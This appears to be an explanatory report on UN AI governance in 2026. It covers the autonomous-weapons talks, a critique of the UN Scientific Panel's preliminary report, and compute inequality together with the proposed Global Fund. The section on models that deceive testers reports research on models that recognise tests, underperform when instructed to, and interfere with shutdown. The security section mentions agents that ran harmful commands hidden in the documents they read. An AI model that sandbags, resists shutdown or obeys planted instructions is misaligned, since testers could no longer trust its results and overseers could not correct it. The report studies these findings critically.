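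The talks on autonomous weapons take place under an older treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and five protocols on particular kinds of weapon. In 2023, Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for new rules on autonomous weapons by 2026, according to Atlas of Wars. A group of government experts then spent three years on possible elements of an agreement and adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report included a definition of these weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

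A large majority of governments wanted to go further. In December 2025, the General Assembly had adopted a resolution on the subject by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). Unlike that resolution, a protocol to the Convention would bind the states that join it, but the Convention's members can adopt one only if they all agree.

In October 2026, a coalition of 50 states, including Brazil, France, Germany and Mexico, called for a strict mandate to negotiate. The group, led by Ireland, wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol the same year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises a report in the Guardian. The United States preferred to let each state set its own controls in line with the existing laws of war.

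The Convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide. Guterres sent a video message urging them towards a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", reports Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. That was more flexible than his words in July, since it left room to restrict some autonomous weapons without banning them. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text became weaker over the week:

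| Time | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | "Negotiate" by 2028 | A legally binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate", or "consider and formulate" | A protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus" | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
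| Saturday, about 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus" | "An instrument" |

The last changes came after Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", which Guterres had used in his message.

The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the result a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called it "an empty agreement". Tegmark's description seems more accurate, since Guterres's 2026 deadline will pass without new rules. States will keep talking for up to two years and have agreed to aim for a text, but they have not decided whether it will be binding. Russia or the United States can block it at any point.

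Opponents of a ban have some serious arguments. The laws of war already forbid attacks that fail to distinguish soldiers from civilians, whatever weapon an army uses. A ban would also be hard to check, because a drone that waits for a human order can look the same from outside as one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other. Supporters reply that existing law does not settle how much control a person must keep over an attack, which is the main thing they want a treaty to settle.

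Reuters reports that some observers and former military officials now say states should be ready to consider a process outside the current framework. Governments went outside the existing framework to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Those treaties did not need the consent of the countries that objected, but neither the United States nor Russia has joined them.

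## What did the UN's scientific panel report, and how sound is it?

The Panel's 40 experts wrote the Preliminary Report in about three months. Their findings on what AI systems can do, and on how poorly outsiders can test them, rest on good evidence, but the evidence for their findings on jobs, elections and mental health is weaker. In a few places the Panel relied on a company's own figures or cited a study that does little to support the claim it was cited for.

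### How the UN chose the experts and how they worked

The UN took applications for the panel for five weeks in the autumn of 2025 and received more than 2,600 from over 140 countries, according to a United Nations Q&A page. Guterres recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 despite American opposition, as reported in Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The 19 women and 21 men come from 37 countries, with at most two from any one country. Most are computer scientists, but the panel also includes economists, doctors and a philosopher.

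The members first met on 3 March and elected Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs. They worked in their seven groups, held more than 60 online meetings and spent three days together in Madrid in April. Bengio told the General Assembly in June that any member could read another group's drafts and join its meetings, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The writing took about six weeks, and the report's figures go up to May. By comparison, the IPCC takes six or seven years over each climate assessment, which leaves time for extensive review of drafts, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

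Ressa called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She explained that 40 people who have to agree move towards the centre, and that the most contested findings needed the most evidence. But if some members thought a danger was greater than the text suggests and others thought it was smaller, the compromise lies between their views and is not a floor for the whole Panel. The Panel also wrote in its disclaimer that it did not expect any member to endorse every point, so the text is not quite the minimum that all 40 accepted.

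The Panel's mandate was to inform policy without prescribing it. At the launch on 1 July, an Al Jazeera correspondent asked why the experts had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would make the Panel's work "very politicized" and damage its ability to provide evidence, according to a United Nations transcript. He said that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts, and gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example. An AFP journalist objected that the IPCC had spent years explaining climate science without much effect. Bengio answered that scientists can still argue for policies outside the Panel, as he and Ressa do.

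Some governments had wanted more from the report. In June, Uruguay asked on behalf of the Group of 77 and China whether it would contain concrete recommendations for developing countries.

The Panel did not keep strictly to its own rule either. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) says that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies build safer systems. It calls a UN platform "one promising option" for talks between governments and AI developers, and says that Guterres's proposed Global Fund for AI "may help". This advice is mild, but two of the three suggestions favour the UN.

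### How fast AI is improving

The first of the report's seven domains is the science of AI, where the main finding is that progress has not slowed and may be accelerating. Much of the evidence comes from benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models.

On Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions that experts designed to be too hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Benjamin Todd reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that it had reached 94% by September.

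A model may have seen the answers to a public test during training, as the Panel acknowledges, so a single score proves little. Scores on many different tests have risen together, which is more persuasive. The research group Epoch AI combines about 40 benchmarks into one index, and the best models have gained 15.3 points a year on it since April 2024, compared with 8.1 before.

The Panel's best-known figure is about AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. The Panel wrote that the length of certain software tasks agents can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. The figure comes from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, which calls its measure the "time horizon".

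METR times skilled people on software tasks that range from a few seconds to many hours. It then gives the tasks to an AI agent and works out how the agent's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose an agent completes nine in ten of the tasks that take a person 15 minutes, half of those that take two hours and one in ten of those that take a working day. Its time horizon is two hours, even if it finishes those two-hour tasks in ten minutes.

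The Panel's chart shows a doubling time of 6.6 months before October 2024 and 4.6 months since then. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (20 November 2026), METR put it at about 3.6 months.

These differences soon add up. The time horizon of the best models was about one hour in March 2025. Twenty months later, in November 2026, it should have been:

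1 hour × 2^(20 ÷ doubling time in months)

| Doubling time | Doublings in 20 months | Expected time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6 months | 3.0 | 8 hours |
| 4.6 months | 4.3 | 20 hours |
| 3.6 months | 5.6 | 47 hours |

METR's November figure for public models was up to 27 hours, on a new, harder set of tasks. That is a doubling every 4.2 months since March 2025. The Panel's range was therefore about right, but its slower end is out of date. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months probably describes a more recent period.

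The measure has limits. An agent that fails half the time cannot simply replace an employee, and the Panel's caption omits the 50% threshold. The tasks are also mostly software work that a computer can check, unlike much office work. METR reports that models are also improving on tasks that are harder to score, but its measurements there are less precise.

The Panel also said that AI may speed up AI research. It wrote that developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code. Its source is a blog post by Google's chief executive, so the figure describes one company, and the share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much of the research it does. The Panel's other evidence was a set of research engineering tasks on which AI agents beat human experts when the work took up to two hours, but did less well when it took eight. The experts expected newer models to do better, and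 METR now finds that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

### Models that deceive testers

Faster progress is more worrying because testers often can't reliably predict how a model will behave. According to the Panel, this is because models can deceive people and can sometimes tell when they are being tested. A model that recognises a test could behave well until the test is over, so a good result would be weak evidence of how it acts afterwards.

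There is good evidence that models recognise tests. In a study the Panel cites, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. The best models did much better than chance, although not quite as well as people.

Evidence that models would use this knowledge to hide their abilities is more limited. The Panel wrote that a model could underperform on a test of dangerous abilities because someone instructed it to, or because it chose to. It cites a study in which van der Weij and colleagues told models to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects and answer other questions normally, which the models could do. The experiment shows how a dishonest company could cheat on a safety test, but not that a model would do so unprompted.

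The Panel also wrote that models have lied and cheated to avoid being shut down. The claim is correct, although the source it cites, a 2024 survey of AI deception, predates the best-known shutdown experiments. In a typical experiment, a model working on a task comes across information that someone is about to switch it off, and some models then interfere with the shutdown. Researchers invented these situations, so the experiments show that models can behave this way but not how often they would in ordinary use. Even a low rate could matter, though, when companies run millions of copies of the same model.

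Outsiders cannot easily settle these questions because the companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. One promising method is to train a second program to detect dishonesty from a model's internal activity, but testers can use it only if the company gives them access to that activity.

### Benefits and jobs

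The second domain is the use of AI in science, health, education and farming. The Panel found that AI built for one specific task brings benefits where services exist to act on its output. In India, for example, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The Panel says the screening programme saved thousands of people from blindness because a network of clinics was already there to treat them.

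Some of the best evidence comes from a randomised trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in mathematics practice than students without AI, and students with a version that gave hints did 127% better. In a later test, students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had practised without AI. The version with hints reduced this harm.

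Other parts of this domain are careless:

- In its summary, the Panel credits automated chemistry laboratories with a tenfold increase in the speed of materials discovery. The main text gives a tenfold increase in data collected, which is not the same as finding new materials ten times faster.
- For the claim that pupils gain from AI tools when teachers are well prepared, the Panel cites a 2017 study of One Laptop per Child, a programme that gave children ordinary laptops.
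- The Panel reports 93% diagnostic accuracy for an AI health assistant that it does not name. The reference is a trade magazine's article about a product of the Russian bank Sber.

On the economy, the third domain, the main finding is that AI's effects are uncertain. Cautious economists expect AI to add less than 1% to productivity over ten years. In one scenario where machines do nearly all the work, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply. According to the UN transcript, Loreto Bravo, who presented this domain in Geneva, said the Panel does not conclude that AI will cause mass unemployment.

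The Panel compares two studies of AI's effect on employment. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to other workers. In Denmark, researchers found almost no effect on employment, hours or pay. The Panel treats the difference as evidence that national institutions shape the outcome. They may, but the comparison cannot show this because the American figure covers only young workers and the Danish one covers workers of all ages.

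### The software flaws that Mythos found

The fourth domain covers security and the environment. Its most striking evidence comes from Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected organisations. In a few weeks of testing, Mythos found many previously unknown flaws in widely used software.

One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, which let an attacker crash a computer by sending it two faulty packets of data. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing program used around the world. Automated testing tools had run the faulty code five million times without detecting the flaw. A model also used publicly known flaws in Linux to write working attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of a machine.

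The developers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The Panel calls this a 1,000% increase, but by its own figures the rise was between 1,300% and 2,000%.

Anthropic supplied much of this evidence and had an interest in making its model look impressive, but other people can check it. Anyone can inspect the code of OpenBSD or FFmpeg, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, published its own account of the repairs. This makes the Mythos findings some of the most reliable in the report.

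It is less clear whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Mythos gave defenders a head start because Anthropic restricted access to it. That advantage will shrink as other developers catch up, and a software fix helps a hospital only after it installs the fix. AI systems are also targets. In one study, attackers hid instructions in documents that coding agents read, and the agents ran harmful commands in up to 84% of attempts.

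The Panel's findings on the environment are much less detailed. It wrote that energy and water use is growing but gave no figures, and noted that companies have no common standard for reporting this use.

### Persuasion and elections

The main finding in the fifth domain, human rights and democracy, is that developers can make a chatbot much more persuasive through extra training and instructions. Extra training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions by another 27%. These increases are relative, so if a conversation with an ordinary model moved people's opinions by 6 points on a 100-point scale, a 51% increase would make that about 9 points. Between 15% and 40% of the most persuasive models' claims were probably false, and false claims were as persuasive as true ones.

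These figures come from controlled experiments, so they are good evidence of what happens in a conversation but weaker evidence about elections, where voters also hear from friends, parties and journalists. Rita Orji, who presented this work in Geneva, said that all the studies measure short-term effects and that most come from a few countries and languages.

The Panel was less careful in its main text, where it wrote of documented cases in which deepfakes "heavily influenced" elections. It later discussed several cases, including Romania's annulled presidential election, and conceded that experts disagree about AI's role.

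The Panel's strongest conclusion here is that harm comes mainly from how companies design and deploy their systems, so deleting false posts one at a time will not solve the problem. Salvaggio (2026), a critic of the Panel, calls that point sensible in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*.

### Flattering chatbots and mental health

The sixth domain covers culture, personal wellbeing and child safety. The Panel found that AI works poorly in most of the world's 7,000 languages and makes some dangerous errors in medical translation. It also reported that an estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes. The Panel wrote that sexual abuse images made with AI are increasing "exponentially", but it gave a figure only for 2025, when the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed more than 8,000 such images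 and videos.

The most serious claim in this domain is that flattering chatbots have contributed to deaths. Researchers call the tendency to flatter and agree with users "sycophancy". It comes partly from training, because people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, and developers train models to produce more of the answers people like. A person who is starting to believe something false or dangerous may therefore get encouragement when they need disagreement.

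The evidence gets weaker as the harm gets more serious. Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in experiments that sycophantic AI made people less considerate towards others and more dependent on it. Psychiatrists have described patients whose delusions grew during long conversations with chatbots, but such reports cannot show how common this is or whether the patients would have become ill anyway. The evidence on deaths is mostly lawsuits and testimony from bereaved families.

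The Panel describes the case of the 14-year-old boy whom Ressa spoke about in Geneva. His mother testified to the US Congress, and the parties settled her lawsuit this year, which leaves the question of cause open. The Panel's summary mentions "documented deaths" linked to sycophancy, but its detailed text says only that court cases allege a link, which is more accurate. More than a billion people use chatbots every week, so some will be in crisis for reasons unrelated to the software. To measure the effect of chatbots, researchers would need to compare similar people who did and did not use one.

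The boy's case is better evidence for the narrower claim that the chatbot did not direct him to help. Companies can correct that failure without waiting for proof that it caused a death.

The Panel also wrote that chatbots gave harmful responses in 9% of interactions in studies of mental health use. It gave no reference for this figure and did not explain what counted as harmful, so it can't be read as a general rate. Studies have also found that talking to a chatbot can reduce loneliness in the short term about as much as talking to a person does.

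### Can governments wait for better evidence?

The seventh domain is governance. The Panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to companies' voluntary promises, and found that hardly anyone measures whether they work. This supports the argument that runs through the report, that governments need evidence to make good decisions, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. The Panel calls this the "evidence dilemma."

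The dilemma is real for jobs. Bengio said at the launch that labour-market studies take a year or two. At the doubling times in the Panel's chart, the time horizon of AI agents grows 12-fold to 37-fold in two years. A study that finds little effect on jobs may therefore be correct about the AI systems of two years ago but give a government little information about current ones.

The problem is smaller when someone can test for a danger before releasing a model. Anthropic tested Mythos early enough to discover what it could do and limit access to it, and software developers began repairing the flaws. Waiting for proof of harm is riskier with models that anyone can download, because nobody can take one back once a developer has published it.

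Governments also can't infer from the dilemma what to do, because acting too soon can lead them to ban something useful or prepare for the wrong danger. Ressa acknowledged that policy made without evidence fails too. The most sensible response is to start with measures that are easy to reverse or that produce evidence, such as safety tests before release and compulsory reports of serious accidents. The European Union already plans to require such reports for high-risk systems.

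### How it compares with the International AI Safety Report

The Panel took the idea of an evidence dilemma from the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also leads. The report grew out of the 2023 Bletchley summit, and its second edition came out in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, with advisers from about 30 countries and several international organisations, including the UN.

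The Safety Report is limited to general-purpose AI. It covers what such AI can do, what risks it creates and how developers and governments can reduce them. The Panel covered a wider subject, including AI's benefits, jobs, languages and children's rights, with less time and space. It wrote only a few lines about biological weapons and listed the subject among the gaps in its evidence, whereas the Safety Report examines it at length. Neither report recommends policies.

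Britain asked the co-chairs in June how they would avoid duplicating the Safety Report. The two reports overlap a lot on safety. The Panel cites the Safety Report for the evidence dilemma, for its account of how AI can diverge from human goals, and for the point that safety depends largely on companies' goodwill, so the agreement between the two reports is not independent confirmation. The Safety Report is the better source on dangerous capabilities. The Panel adds evidence on society and the economy, and it has a mandate from the General Assembly, which the Safety Report lacks.

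### Is the Panel independent?

Two days after Bengio and Ressa presented the report in Geneva, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden questioned the Panel's independence. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) wrote in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that they had no evidence of improper influence, but they objected that readers cannot check for it.

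The Panel named its donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. But it did not publish the amount or conditions of each donation, or its members' financial and professional interests. Its secretariat is part of the UN's technology office, which has its own policies to promote.

The United Nations had addressed some of these concerns before the critics raised them. Panel members must disclose any interest that could create a conflict, the secretariat does not direct their scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. These rules largely answer one of the critics' questions, whether governments can filter the Panel's conclusions as they do with the IPCC's summaries. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries had wanted governments to have some say in guiding the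 Panel, and richer countries opposed it.

Panel members declare their interests to the UN, but the declarations are not public. A reader of the report therefore cannot check, for example, whether any member has a connection to Sber, Google or another company whose figures the Panel used. The European Union asked in June how the Panel manages conflicts of interest, since many members have ties to technology companies or AI laboratories. Ressa told the same meeting that the members had felt the pull of governments and of an industry that funds much of the field, and that they had "held the line". That may well be true, but published declarations would be better evidence than her statement.

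Tucker and colleagues also criticised the Panel for hiding its disagreements. The criticism is strong because documenting disagreement is part of the Panel's stated task. Ressa spoke of "hair-tearing frustration" during the drafting, yet the report does not record what the members argued about or how many took each side. The IPCC gives a confidence level for its main findings. If the Panel had done the same, readers could have seen at once that the evidence on software flaws is much stronger than the evidence on chatbots and deaths.

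Another objection is that the Panel warned against relying on developers' own tests, then used evidence from developers and groups close to them. This is fair for Google's 75% figure but less fair for METR's doubling time, because METR is a non-profit outside the companies, though it relies on them for early access to some models. Whether outsiders can check a result is a better test of the evidence than how close its source is to developers.

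The critics also asked why the Panel gave more attention to frontier models and catastrophic risk than to the harms of existing systems. The report contains long passages on deepfakes, discrimination, languages and children, so the imbalance is smaller than they suggest. But they are right that the Panel did not explain how it ranked its subjects. Bengio told the General Assembly only that the members had chosen the themes they considered most pressing for policy.

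Among other changes, Tucker and colleagues proposed published rules for reaching conclusions, a standing committee on conflicts of interest and pooled funding that no donor can tie to a particular project. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that first proposed the Panel, and the website that published the article has received money from the Omidyar Network. The article discloses both facts at the end.

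### What the Panel will publish next

The Panel plans to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027, according to a United Nations (2026) press release. If it is ready for the Dialogue's May session, the experts will have had about ten months from July to prepare it, more than three times as long as they had for the first report. They also intend to consult outside scientists, which they had little time to do in the spring.

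Before then, the Panel can issue shorter "thematic briefs" on urgent subjects. Its list of possible topics includes the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of governance instruments, and uses of AI in space, courts and financial markets. The European Union asked for briefs on several other subjects, including jobs, cybersecurity and the malicious use of AI. Bengio asked governments to pay for more in-person meetings because the three days in Madrid had sped up the work so much.

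## Who holds the computing power, and what did delegates propose to do about it?

The United Nations Panel reported that the United States had about 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers in 2025. China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%. These figures are a reasonable estimate of where the machines were in early 2025, but they don't show who owns them or who can use them, which may matter more to a government deciding whether to buy chips, rent them or ask other countries for help.

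### Where the 75% figure comes from

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, produced the figure by searching company announcements and existing lists for large AI systems. They included a system if it had at least 1% of the performance of the world's most powerful AI supercomputer at the time. They added up the advertised performance of each system's chips and recorded which country it was in. They counted only the 500 systems they could find, so some larger ones may be missing.

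The researchers estimate that they found only 10% to 20% of the world's computing capacity. They covered about half of Meta's computing power but none of Apple's. Chinese owners may have become more secretive about their systems, but the researchers concluded that this had not affected their coverage. They checked their national totals against other data and consider the shares broadly representative, although one large new system could shift them.

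The size of the American lead also depends on how computing power is measured. In the calculation behind the 75% figure, the United States had about five times as much computing power as China. The researchers also converted the totals into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, counting the extra speed newer chips gain from less precise arithmetic. On that measure, the United States had the equivalent of 850,000 H100s, nearly eight times China's 110,000, and the European Union had 50,000.

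These figures are for March 2025, sixteen months before the Dialogue. Epoch AI, which hosts the dataset, found the same shares in May 2025. It has since retired the dataset and now uses customs and production records to estimate where AI chips are located, as it explains in *Geopolitics of AI*.

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then, so the five companies would have owned the equivalent of about 14 million.

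Who holds computing power can depend on whether chips are counted by location or by owner. If Microsoft builds a data centre in Malaysia, the chips there count as Malaysian by location but as Microsoft's by ownership. A researcher in Nairobi can also rent time on a machine in Virginia, so a country with no supercomputers still has some access to compute if it can pay.

A country that builds a large data centre still depends on a few companies for its chips. According to the Panel, one company has at least 80% of the world market at each of three stages of chip production: Nvidia in design, TSMC in the manufacture of the most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML in the machines that print them.

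### How a lack of compute becomes a lack of say

A country without enough computing power cannot train a frontier model. The most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and used as much electricity as 250,000 households. The chips and their supporting hardware cost about $7 billion. Few governments could pay for such a system. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13.

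A country that cannot train such models receives them as finished products and has limited means of testing them. Some tests need little compute. For example, a health ministry can ask a chatbot a thousand medical questions in Nepali and have doctors check the answers. But testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack may take many long runs and a lot of compute. Some tests also require access to the model's internal workings, which the company can refuse, so compute alone would not enable a country to run them.

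A country that uses foreign models depends on their suppliers, which can raise prices, change the model or cut off customers. The Panel warned of the "coercive power of withdrawing compute support". RAND, a think tank, found that American chatbots received about 93% of visits to the main chatbot websites in August 2025 and Chinese ones about 6%. These figures understate the use of Chinese models, since people who download a model and run it themselves do not appear in website traffic.

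A country without its own computing power also has less influence over standards. Engineers who have built and tested a system know which requirements are practical, so they tend to shape the first draft, and other delegations react to it. The Panel concluded that countries without their own infrastructure or testing capacity risk losing their best researchers and their influence over global standards.

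This last step is the weakest part of the argument. The European Union had about one-seventeenth as many H100s as the United States, yet its AI Act influences other countries because companies want to sell to Europeans. Moldova's ambassador told the Dialogue that his country was adopting the EU's rules into its own law. A large market can therefore give a government influence even when it has comparatively little computing power, but most poorer countries lack a large market too.

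Gilles Thonet of the International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes technical standards, said that every country has an equal seat there, whatever the size of its economy. More than a third of the countries on its joint AI committee are developing economies. That share is encouraging, but a seat is less useful to a country that cannot spare an engineer to attend.

### The session on AI divides

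About 500 people attended the discussion on Monday afternoon, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Bridging AI divides*. A Senegalese minister co-chaired the discussion with Jovan Kurbalija of DiploFoundation, which trains diplomats.

Pedro Manuel Moreno, the acting head of the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, told delegates that the world would spend nearly $800 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, and that two economies host most of the investment in AI and chips. The least developed and lower-middle-income countries receive 10% of investment in strategic industries such as AI, chips and clean energy, half their share in other industries.

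Moreno explained that the obstacles reinforce each other. A data centre needs reliable electricity, water for cooling, fast connections, skilled staff and predictable rules on data in the same place, and investors go elsewhere if any of these is missing.

Governments agreed that the gap was serious but emphasised different remedies:

- **Bangladesh** asked for the Global Fund to start work and for the poorest countries to get compute on easier terms. It also wanted investment in small, cheap models that work in the languages of the Global South.
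- **Botswana** was impatient with advice to find partners, and asked the Dialogue for a fund and something "more actionable".
- **Namibia** said the $800 billion would "definitely not go towards developing countries". It asked for finance, and for universities in richer countries to train large numbers of young people from poorer ones.
- **Pakistan** warned of a permanent order in which most countries are "rule takers", and proposed shared ownership of models, datasets and access to compute.
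- **Algeria** said that a country without its own digital foundations would be asked to govern a technology it could not shape.
- **Brazil** argued that perhaps only two countries could master every layer of AI. The others should reduce their dependence gradually, by using several suppliers and investing in the layers that matter most to them.
- **China** said countries should be free to choose AI products without anyone forcing them to take sides.

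The proposals from Bangladesh and Brazil are the most practical because neither requires a country to catch up with the United States. Pakistan's plan would require American or Chinese companies to share what they own, and the Pakistani minister did not explain why they would agree.

Nepal also supported the Fund. Japan, Australia and Ireland did not mention it. Japan and Australia described the training they already provide in other countries, mainly in Asia, the Pacific and Africa. Amazon Web Services, which runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses, was on the speakers' list, but nobody answered when the chair called its representative.

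### What developing countries and their allies asked for

Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China (2026), called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and said the Dialogue's success would depend on whether more developing countries gained access to knowledge, infrastructure, finance and technology. It asked for permanent support for universities, regulators and research centres instead of isolated training courses.

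The South Centre made more specific demands in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), calling for results that outsiders could measure and audit, and for money to back them.

Two networks of civil society groups from developing countries, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, made the strongest criticism. Lean (2026), in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, reports that the networks called the AI industry neocolonial in a joint statement. They argued that poorer countries supply the industry's minerals, land, water and low-paid labour but have little influence over it and receive little of the benefit.

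| Issue | Group of 77 and China | South Centre | The two civil society networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | "Innovative voluntary financing options"; does not name the Global Fund | Set up the Global Fund | Global commitments to support AI infrastructure in the South, and a public compute facility |
| Technology transfer | Must remain part of cooperation | Should be mandatory | Support for locally led infrastructure and models |
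| Data | Explore "Data for Development" and strengthen national data governance | Treat training data as a sovereign resource that each country controls | Give communities rights over the use and reuse of their data |
| Companies | No specific demands | Use open-source AI to avoid dependence on one supplier | A binding treaty on corporate human rights abuses |

The Group of 77's caution is understandable because its more than 130 members want different things from technology companies. Oman, for example, told the session it was planning data centres that would use several gigawatts of power, and a government that hopes to attract large technology companies has little reason to demand a treaty against them.

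The South Centre demanded mandatory technology transfer, which would need a treaty or national laws because the Dialogue cannot impose anything. It would also be hard to enforce against a company that can stay out of a country. Voluntary transfer is easier to arrange, but the technology's owner decides what to share and when to stop sharing it.

The disagreement about data could cause conflict within countries. Suppose a health ministry wants to license hospital records from an indigenous region to an AI company. The ministry can decide if the data are a sovereign resource, but a community with its own rights over the data can object. The South Centre's proposal protects a country from foreign companies but does less to protect a community from its own government.

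The civil society networks also wanted international cooperation to follow the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". The phrase comes from climate negotiations, where it means that every country must act but richer countries must do more. For AI, the networks wanted richer countries to commit to supporting infrastructure in poorer ones. This commitment would go further than the voluntary finance the Group of 77 requested, and richer governments are less likely to accept it.

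### The proposed Global Fund for AI

The idea of a fund came from the UN's High-level Advisory Body in 2024. In the Global Digital Compact that September, member states asked Secretary-General António Guterres for voluntary ways to pay for capacity-building that took the idea into account, but they did not create a fund, according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*. Guterres sent his report to the General Assembly in July 2025. Its aim was for every country to reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*.

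At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres called for $3 billion, which he described as less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (Global Issues, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). The comparison is correct only for companies with revenue above $300 billion, such as Amazon, Apple and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The money would pay for skills, data, affordable compute and local innovation.

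He promised in Geneva that the recommendations would go to the Assembly "shortly", according to the UN transcript. By then, the Assembly had asked for and received options but had not set up a fund.

Guterres also said that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars in 2025, and that public investment in AI capacity for developing countries was "a rounding error" by comparison. Even his full $3 billion would be small:

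$3 billion ÷ annual investment × 365 = days of investment

| Spending on AI infrastructure | Amount | $3 billion as a share | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in 2025, according to Guterres | About $500 billion | 0.6% | 2.2 days |
| World spending in 2026, according to UNCTAD | About $800 billion | 0.4% | 1.4 days |

Colossus cost about $35,000 per chip, including supporting hardware. At that price, $3 billion would buy roughly 86,000 chips. If the fund divided them equally among the 118 countries that had joined none of the AI initiatives the advisory body counted, each would get about 730. Spending the full $3 billion on chips would leave no money for electricity, buildings, staff or training.

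A fund of this size would be too small, compared with private investment, to help any country compete with the leading AI companies in building frontier models. But 730 chips could still be very useful to a national university that has none. Its researchers could adapt an existing model to local languages, train small models and run tests.

Voluntary funding is a more serious weakness, because a donor can leave after two years but a data centre needs electricity and repairs for as long as it runs. Donors may also have their own interests, and Tech Policy Press' *UN Reaches Consensus on AI* argues that any new fund, or any system for donating goods and services, must prevent conflicts of interest. If a cloud company donates computing time, for example, a ministry may build its services on that company's system and have to pay full price once the donation runs out. The fund could reduce this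 risk by accepting cash and letting countries choose their supplier.

### The network of capacity-building centres

The Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building started on 5 July, the day before the Dialogue. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* reports that representatives of 19 countries and organisations from four continents signed the network's cooperation framework in Geneva after nearly two years of preparation, but it does not list the signatories. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai was a founding member and helped coordinate the launch.

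Guterres gave a higher figure the next day, saying more than 20 member states had nominated centres. Both figures could be correct, since a government can nominate a centre that has not yet signed.

The members plan to develop training programmes, share knowledge and promote open computing infrastructure. Brazil's ambassador, Eugenio Vargas Garcia, said two Brazilian institutions were joining and described the network as a voluntary way for universities and laboratories to pool courses and other resources. He thought the UN already had enough ideas about capacity-building and needed to carry them out.

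The network can start without waiting for the Assembly to agree on a fund, and universities can share courses they have already written at little cost. But nobody has to contribute compute, and "promote" is a vague commitment. For now, the network is more likely to help countries that lack teachers than those short of chips.

### Countries that pool their compute

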